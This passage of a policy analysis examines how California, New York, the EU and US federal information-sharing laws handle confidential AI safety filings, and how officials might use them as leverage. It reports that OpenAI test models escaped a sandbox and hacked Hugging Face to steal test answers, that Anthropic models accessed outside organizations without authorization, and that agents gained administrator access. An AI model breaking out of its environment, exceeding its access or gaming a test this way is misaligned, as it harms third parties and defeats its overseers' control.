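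This list omits the summaries of internal-use assessments, and the office must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know." Together these rules work somewhat like a firewall clause between the office and the attorney general, who enforces the law. But SB 53 does not expressly prohibit sharing the summaries, and the attorney general can subpoena the underlying assessment from the company. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict such sharing, because federal officials may need the information to deal with a national security threat.

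Unlike some other laws on shared safety information, SB 53 has no clause limiting how that information may be used. If an incident report reached the attorney general, the act would not stop prosecutors from using it as evidence in a case under SB 53 or another law.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law copies much of California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. They differ more in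 their rules for confidential filings. New York's rules are in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that holds the filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
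| Sharing of internal-use summaries | Not on the list of filings that officials may share | With other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public report on incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

New York's office must consider sending both incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state attorney general. It may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a filing, but does not have to. The law also has no clause limiting how the information can be used, so a developer's own account of the dangers of an unreleased model could go to the attorney general, who can sue the developer.

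The filings are supposed to be exempt from New York's public-records law, but the exemption cites the wrong section. It covers internal-use assessments filed under section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway because its purpose is clear, but someone seeking the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them.

The office has broad rulemaking authority but narrow power to punish, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority as broad in both rulemaking and enforcement. Through rulemaking, the office can require more information after an incident, and can even require developers to publish it. Only the attorney general can seek the million-dollar fines. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day, which comes to $365,000 a year, for failing to file a statement about its ownership and contact details, or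 for not correcting false information in it.

The choice of department may matter more than these fines. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and the National Rifle Association accused the department's former head of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with the group. The department has no comparable licensing power over AI developers, although they cannot lawfully operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. Threatening to write stricter reporting rules would be a clumsy way to pressure one company, because the rules would also bind its competitors.

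### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Many people expected these laws to cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests in order to test its models. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

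California and New York define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm: injury or death after someone gains access to a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category requires no harm, but Arnold and Llerena show how difficult its conditions are to meet:

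- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- This must have happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior. The condition is arguably met, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
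- The behavior must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition, because a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties.

California officials reached a similar conclusion. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

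Even if the law had applied, OpenAI could have satisfied it with very little. An invented report might read as follows:

| Required item | Sufficient answer |
|---|---|
| Date | July 2026, with the day |
| Why the incident qualifies | Models bypassed the developer's controls during a test |
| Short description | Models left a test environment and entered another company's servers |
| Internal use? | Yes |

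The public already knew more than this. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI explained its own role on July 21. If OpenAI first learned of the attack around July 16, SB 53 would have given it until July 31 to file. A report like the one above would have given officials no bargaining power, because it would have contained no damaging fact that was still secret.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had little to lose. Its worst incident was already public, and a broader reporting duty would make its competitors disclose theirs. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Newsom should have signed his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first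 rogue AI hacks*).

### What the filings are worth as leverage

The fines alone give either state little leverage. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. It takes in the equivalent of California's maximum fine, $1 million, in about eight minutes. Under the formula given earlier, a filing that raised the chance of one such fine from zero to 100% would create $1 million of leverage. Even 100 such fines would equal about 13 hours of revenue.

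California's division of powers further weakens a threat based on the filings. The Office of Emergency Services, which the governor oversees, holds the filings but cannot sue. The attorney general can sue but is elected separately from the governor, so an official at the Office of Emergency Services could not credibly promise a developer that the attorney general would overlook a violation.

The filings would be more useful in cases under other laws. Suppose a developer promises in its public framework to have certain safeguards in place before staff use a new model widely, but its confidential summary shows that staff used the model this way for two months without those safeguards. Under SB 53, the company would face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The attorney general might also argue that the company had misled its customers, and ask a court to stop it from testing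 new models until it fixed its safeguards. Such an order could cost a developer racing to release its next model far more than the fine.

Officials could also learn from the summaries which company's internal models were the most advanced or the least controlled. The comparison would be rough, because each developer chooses its own methods and neither law prescribes a common format. Officials may get better at interpreting the summaries. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

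In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that OpenAI had made several concessions during negotiations over its corporate restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists commitments to prioritize safety, use charitable assets for their intended purpose and stay in California. Bonta's leverage came from the state's authority over charities, since a nonprofit controlled OpenAI.

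### Enforcement so far

No confidential filing under SB 53 is known to have become public, and no fine under the law is publicly known. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report, due January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

The known accusations of violations were based on public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). In September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). An outside group could make both accusations because SB 53 requires developers to publish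 their frameworks and follow them, but nobody outside government can base accusations on the internal-use summaries, which are confidential.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

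During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. The admission was far more damaging than anything a short incident report would have contained, and Bonta made it public in the complaint. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. That alleged access comes closer than the Hugging Face attack to the fourth category of reportable incident, which concerns a developer's own controls, although the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

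Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding most of what his office asked for. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to the complaint, the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, and companies resist subpoenas for many reasons, including cost and legal privilege. But if the allegations are accurate, OpenAI chose to risk a lawsuit rather than hand over the details. This suggests that detailed safety information can be valuable to an official who can use it in court, even when a four-line statutory report is not.

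### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override both laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Federal officials are also building their own sources of information. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that developers had begun work on adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out, and that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other companies.

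Both state laws let their agencies accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. In New York, a developer that chose this option would still have to send the state a copy of each incident report. In California it might not have to, because the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state. If California accepted a standard without that requirement, the federal government could become the only government with some of these reports.

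SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal agency could therefore write a confidentiality term that stopped a developer from telling California about an incident. If the contract itself were secret, the state might never learn that there was an incident to report.

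## Model reports to the European AI Office

In California, one agency holds the confidential filings, and a separately elected official can sue over them. The European Union combines these jobs in its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Office receives more detailed filings than either US state. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

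### What developers file and what they publish

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk," meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

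According to a summary of the law by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these developers must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these broad duties into specific commitments that companies can choose to sign.

| Filing | Contents | Deadline | What the public sees |
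|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Two weeks | The model's place on a Commission list |
| Safety framework | How the company assesses and limits systemic risks | Five business days after the company adopts it | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The model's abilities, risk assessments, safeguards and outside evaluations | By the time the model goes on the market | A summary, on the same condition |
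| Incident report | Timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause and corrective action | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Nothing required |

In the public summaries, companies may omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Every provider of a general-purpose model, even a less powerful one, must also publish a summary of the model's training data.

The model report could be especially useful to an official looking for leverage, because in it the company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If one of those conditions later occurred and the company kept selling the model, the Office could use the company's own standard against it.

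The incident reports go much further than California's short description. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP's analysis, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These updates would show an official when the company was most vulnerable to pressure.

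### Powers to investigate, restrict and fine

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the enforcement powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, model reports and other evidence of compliance |
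| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

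*Article 101* applies the 3% limit on fines to refused information requests too, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing to provide information or access. The Commission can therefore fine a company for withholding information without first proving that its model is dangerous.

These sums make a filing far more valuable as leverage than it would be in California. A developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion the next year. If a damaging model report raised the chance of that fine by 20 percentage points, it would add about $400 million of leverage. The same increase in the chance of California's $1 million fine would add $200,000.

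Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can request its weights, its source code and any other access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs of their activity. This stops the company from learning which tests the Office uses, but it may also keep the company from knowing what the Office has found.

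The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the company broke the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent to the US shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June, although a US export control requires no violation by the developer.

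The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2. The Omnibus also gave the Office more power over products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. For these products, the Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

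### Limits on using the information

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must protect it against theft, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also bind officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. Leaking a model report to pressure a company would therefore be illegal.

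Each information request must state its legal basis and purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the documents the findings cite, with confidential parts redacted, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the evidence in full. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

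These safeguards work best once a dispute becomes formal. If an official hinted in a meeting that a company should change its business plans, a court might have no decision to review. The threat of a fine could also last for years, because the Commission has five years from a violation to impose one and each information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

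The Commission can also close a case in exchange for concessions. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. Unlike a private promise not to investigate, this forbearance is open and limited to commitments that address the risk.

The Omnibus includes a use-limitation clause, like those in some US laws on shared security information. It restricts the use of information about AI products to "the purpose of this Regulation." But the clause covers only information collected under the new article on those products, so it does not cover model reports. An explanatory passage in the Omnibus says that information from AI Act supervision may be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. That passage helps courts interpret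 the law but does not bind the Commission by itself.

No firewall clause separates the AI Office from the Commission's trade officials, who negotiate with the United States on behalf of the whole EU. President Trump has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) mentions this threat in connection with the Office's new powers. The Commission might delay a strong case against an American developer to get better trade terms, or open a weak one so that it has something to give up. Confidentiality rules would do little to prevent either, because trade officials would only need to know that a case existed, not what the model report contained.

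Trade pressure can also weaken the Office. A developer that expects the US government to protect it from a fine has less reason to make concessions.

### Mythos and the July incidents

Before August, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. Stan reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The delay shows how little leverage the Commission had without formal powers, although the approaching August deadline may have given Anthropic a reason to cooperate.

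The US government could also have limited what the Commission learned. Its June export controls on Mythos 5 would have applied to European officials too. If giving access were illegal in its home country, a developer would have to break that law or risk a fine for refusing.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Accounts differ on how the Commission found out. A Commission official said both companies had reported the incidents privately before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, a lawmaker who helped write the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. If the official is right, the Commission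 briefly had information that the public did not, but there is no sign that it used this to win a concession.

The Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The replies should let the Office compare rival developers, though only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, by Agence Europe's count.

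On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier's statement was informal pressure, but it concerned safety and responded to events already public, so he could have made it without any confidential filing.

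In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. This request looks like ordinary regulation because it closely matched the danger.

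It is less clear whether the Commission can punish the companies for the incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a lawyer called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test model as one the company has put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

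The exemption may also be weaker for one of OpenAI's two models, which the company had already released when it described the attack. If that model was on sale in the EU during the test, OpenAI could not easily argue that the test came before its release. Confidential answers about dates and affected customers could settle this and might greatly change the chance of a fine.

### Unequal treatment and the lack of documented misuse

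Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, but Meta did not. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests and more detailed questions. This difference is reasonable because the Office already receives standard reports from signatories, but it also makes a voluntary code harder to refuse. Signing does not guarantee that the Commission will consider a company compliant. The Omnibus says codes of practice do not grant a presumption of compliance, although CSET described the Code as giving signatories one.

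Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request in the first round because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Not sending them requests could avoid duplicate work, or it could reward companies that cooperate informally. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the Commission has not published a list of recipients.

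No developer complains of unequal treatment in press accounts of the Office's first months, and there is no documented misuse of a filing. No fine under the new powers is publicly known, so the Office has had few chances to trade leniency for a concession.

After only four months, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the Office has not misused filings. If it misused filings against 5% of 30 companies each year, and one in five of those companies complained publicly, the expected number of complaints in four months would be 0.1. The chance of hearing none would be about 90%.

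## Laws that forbid using shared information against its source

For most of the past decade, US companies have given the federal government details of cyberattacks and software flaws under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which forbids regulators to use those details against them. The Act is a working example of a use-limitation clause and helps show how far such clauses can reduce informational leverage. It also matters directly for AI because the clearinghouse for software flaws that the Trump administration launched in July 2026 relies on the Act's protections.

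Sharing under the Act is voluntary. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators," the technical facts needed to describe a threat, such as a software flaw, a way around a security control, or the damage an attack caused. It also covers defensive measures, such as a method of blocking malicious traffic.

### What the Act protects

The text in the U.S. Code contains six main protections:

| Clause | Rule | Limit |
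|---|---|---|
| Public records | Officials must withhold shared information from anyone who requests it under federal or state public-records laws | Also makes it harder for outsiders to check how officials used it |
| Privilege | Sharing does not give up trade secret protection or legal privilege | Investigators can still demand information by other lawful means |
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing that follows the Act | Covers sharing with the government only through certain channels |
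| Personal data | Companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat | Does not require them to remove business secrets |
| Permitted uses | Agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity, for responding to specific serious threats, for protecting children and for prosecuting listed crimes | The serious threats include economic harm |
| Regulatory use | No federal, state, tribal or local government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | The information may inform cybersecurity regulations |

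The exception in the last row lets an agency learn from the reports without punishing the companies that sent them. If ten banks reported attacks through the same remote-access software, a regulator could write a rule requiring every bank to secure it, but could not use the reports to fine those banks. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) describes the exception as narrow. But the exception also covers the "implementation" of regulations, which might include applying an existing rule more strictly.

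The word "lawful" may leave another gap, because a regulator could argue that a company's poor security was illegal and that the bar therefore does not apply. According to the guidance, agencies may not use shared information in enforcement actions against the companies that shared it, but the guidance does not have the force of law.

The bar protects any company, not only the one that shared the information. If Amazon had shared its June report on Fable's safeguards under the Act, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was illegally using the report to regulate another company. Commerce could have replied that Amazon's phone call was an ordinary warning outside the Act, which does not restrict other lawful disclosures.

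The Act limits what officials may do with shared information, but it has no firewall clause to restrict which officials receive it. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to pass shared indicators automatically to other agencies, including the Commerce and Defense departments. It also exempts information sharing from rules on private contacts with officials who are making a decision.

### When an agency finds the same flaw itself

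Suppose a software company reports under the Act that attackers exploited a flaw in its login system. Later, an agency that can fine the company finds the same flaw. The Act prevents the agency from using the report, but not from using facts it obtained independently.

| How the agency found the flaw | Can it fine the company? |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection by staff who never saw the report | Yes |
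| A separate report that another law required the company to file | Yes |
| An inspection the agency ordered because of the report | Probably not |
| Routine inspection by someone who had read the report | Unclear |

The second answer follows from a clause that preserves the lawful use of other disclosures, even when they duplicate information shared under the Act. The third depends on what counts as using a report. A version of the bill in the Cyber Policy Portal barred information only from being "directly used" to regulate. The enacted law omits "directly," which suggests that it also covers indirect uses, such as choosing which company to inspect.

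The last case is difficult because officials cannot forget what they have read. An inspector who remembers the report may examine the login system more closely without meaning to, and may not know whether they would have found the flaw anyway.

Criminal courts have faced the same problem. Oliver North, a White House aide involved in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress in 1987 under a promise that prosecutors would not use what he said. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit set aside his convictions because the trial court had not made sure that witnesses' evidence was unaffected by his testimony. In such cases, prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. The 2015 Act has no similar rule for regulators.

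### GOLD EAGLE

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury Department to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to create a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, 2026. It is meant to fix flaws quickly now that AI can find them much faster.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes how the clearinghouse works. It takes in reports of flaws, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which are most urgent and work on repairs. At launch, administrators were still building a way to tell affected organizations about flaws without leaking them to attackers. An official said the search for flaws would also use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

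A company has good reasons to hesitate before giving the government a list of its unrepaired flaws. Customers might sue, regulators might treat the list as an admission, and competitors that exchange such information might worry about antitrust law. The 2015 Act addresses all three concerns. A senior official told reporters that the Act made GOLD EAGLE possible and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the Act.

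But the Act protects only those who share information. As Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out, it does not authorize the clearinghouse itself. By September the government had not said which law did, which companies were participating, or what terms they had accepted.

A company's protection also depends on where it sends its report. The bar on regulatory use applies to information shared with any federal agency under the Act, but protection from lawsuits generally requires sharing through the Department of Homeland Security or with the company's own regulator. GOLD EAGLE is part of the Treasury, but GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that it works within an existing platform at Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. Companies that submit flaws through that platform probably receive both protections.

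GOLD EAGLE could still affect how banks are regulated. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), bank supervisors might refer to GOLD EAGLE in future guidance on managing software flaws. The exception for cybersecurity regulations would probably allow this. A supervisor could then criticize a bank for ignoring a GOLD EAGLE warning without using anything the bank itself had reported.

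### Lapses and renewals

The Act had a ten-year term and expired on September 30, 2025. About six weeks later, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026, without changing its other provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). A spending law then extended it to September 30, 2026, and a stopgap bill moved the date to December 11, as reported in DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

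Two weeks into the 2025 lapse, industry sources said in Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) that companies were sharing information with the government more slowly because they were consulting their lawyers more often. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing cyber threat information, described a smaller effect in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He said there had not been "too much change," but that uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from taking part. Both accounts could be right, since Daniel was speaking after Congress had restored the protections, but neither measured how much companies shared.

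If the Act expires, it still protects information shared while it was in force, but not information shared later. If it lapsed on December 11, a company that reported an attack on December 10 and sent more details on December 14 would be protected only for the first message. During the 2025 lapse, Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have retroactively restored protection from lawsuits.

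A longer renewal was still uncertain in early November. The House's annual defense bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate's did not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups asked negotiators to include the ten-year extension in the final bill, arguing that AI had made fast sharing more urgent. The administration also wanted a simple extension.

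The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He wants the renewal to prohibit officials from threatening social media companies into restricting speech. His proposal would limit leverage by banning a kind of pressure, regardless of what information officials had, whereas the 2015 Act restricts how officials use certain information.

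### The 2002 and 2022 laws

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the government about the security of systems such as power grids. If a company submits information in good faith, nobody may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. That wording is weaker than the 2015 Act's because it lets a regulator treat the information as a lead and gather separate evidence. But the 2002 Act has a much stronger penalty for leaks. An official who knowingly discloses the information without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose their job.

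The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. Congress made this reporting compulsory because it had decided that voluntary sharing did not give the government a complete picture of cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Governments may not regulate a company using information they obtained "solely" from its report, unless the regulator accepts these reports in place of those it requires itself. An agency that learns the same facts from another source can act on them.

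The 2022 law also gives companies a reason to report promptly. If a company fails to report and the government has to subpoena the information, officials can pass it to prosecutors and regulators. Lawmakers could use the same approach for AI incidents by protecting only developers that report on time.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

The 2015 Act would cover only a small part of what AI developers tell the government. A technique for bypassing a model's safeguards may count as a cyber threat indicator because it is a way to defeat a security control, but a launch date, a test of biological capabilities or a general assessment of internal risks probably would not. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add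 threats such as distillation attacks.

In June, Anthropic promised to report significant bypasses of its safeguards. If such a report qualified for protection under the Act, Commerce could not lawfully use it to justify restoring the export controls. But Commerce could argue that the Act did not apply because Anthropic had sent the report to meet its commitments.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), the Senate bill on testing AI systems, has no such protection. Copying the 2015 Act's ban on regulatory use would not work well, because the bill's testing program is meant to inform regulation. Lawmakers could instead add three narrower rules:

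- A use-limitation clause could let the Energy Department use test results to assess and reduce risks from AI, but not to help another agency win a contract dispute.
- A firewall clause could keep the results from officials who negotiate contracts or trade agreements.
- A data-minimization clause could let testers examine a model on the developer's computers, so that the government did not keep a copy of the weights.

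### What the clauses can stop

A ban on regulatory use works best against leverage that comes from using the information as evidence. An agency that cannot use a report to penalize a company also has less to offer by agreeing not to penalize it. The ban does little to stop an official from timing a demand around a launch or comparing one company with its rivals. In the invented example near the start of this account, a ban that officials always obeyed would remove the $0.4 billion of leverage from using the filing as evidence, but not the $0.2 billion from the threatened leak.

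Violations would be hard to detect, because an access log can show who opened a report but not whether it influenced a later inspection. The 2015 Act requires systems for auditing how officials handle the information, and inspectors general must review every two years whether later uses were appropriate. The Congressional Research Service says that recent reviews found no sharing of personal data in violation of the Act, but this does not show whether a regulator used a report to choose a target.

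Statistics could help detect misuse if many companies shared information. Suppose an agency inspects a random 5% of all companies each year, and 40 companies have reported flaws. About two of those 40 should be inspected, and the probability that eight or more would be inspected by chance is less than 1 in 1,000. But among the five developers with CAISI testing agreements, a similar pattern would be almost impossible to distinguish from coincidence.

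The remedies are also limited. Agencies must have sanctions for officials who knowingly and willfully break the Act's rules, but according to the guidance, the Act gives no one a right to sue over violations. A fined company could argue in court that the agency had relied on protected information. If the agency used informal pressure instead, as in Europe, the company might have no decision to challenge.

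### The cost of strict limits

A strict ban could prevent a regulator from acting on a danger. Suppose a developer shares evidence that its model can break into hospital computers, but keeps selling the model. The 2015 Act would let officials use the evidence to warn hospitals, because it allows them to respond to a specific threat of death. But regulators could not rely on it to order the developer to stop selling the model. They would have to find the problem another way while hospitals remained at risk.

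This drawback is easier to accept for ordinary cyberattacks, because the company sharing the information is often the victim. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability made the product that creates the danger. Defenders of strict limits can reply that the developer might not have told anyone without protection. That argument is serious when sharing is voluntary, but weaker when the law already requires a report and penalizes companies that hide information.

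A better rule for AI would let the government use a filing to order a company to fix the danger described in it, but not to make unrelated demands. The order would have to be written and open to court review. If such a rule had covered Amazon's report in June, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to fix Fable's safeguards, but it would have found it harder to justify demanding influence over the release of future models. Officials might have argued that the weakness in Fable showed why they needed that influence, and a judge would have had to decide whether the connection was close enough.

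## Selective enforcement and leaks by insurance and bank supervisors

None of the AI disputes described so far is a documented case of selective enforcement based on confidential safety filings. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but officials had relied mainly on contract emails and public statements. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office in August, called the administration's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard." Such inconsistent treatment can come from haste as easily as from favoritism.

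Financial supervisors have held companies' secrets for much longer than AI agencies. They inspect private records, keep most of what they find confidential, and choose which violations to pursue. The best-known dispute over that choice involved New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will hold the state's AI filings.

### NRA v. Vullo

Maria Vullo headed the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) when it began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. Some of the policies covered intentional shootings, and New York law does not allow such coverage. According to the NRA, the inquiry started with a tip from a gun-control group.

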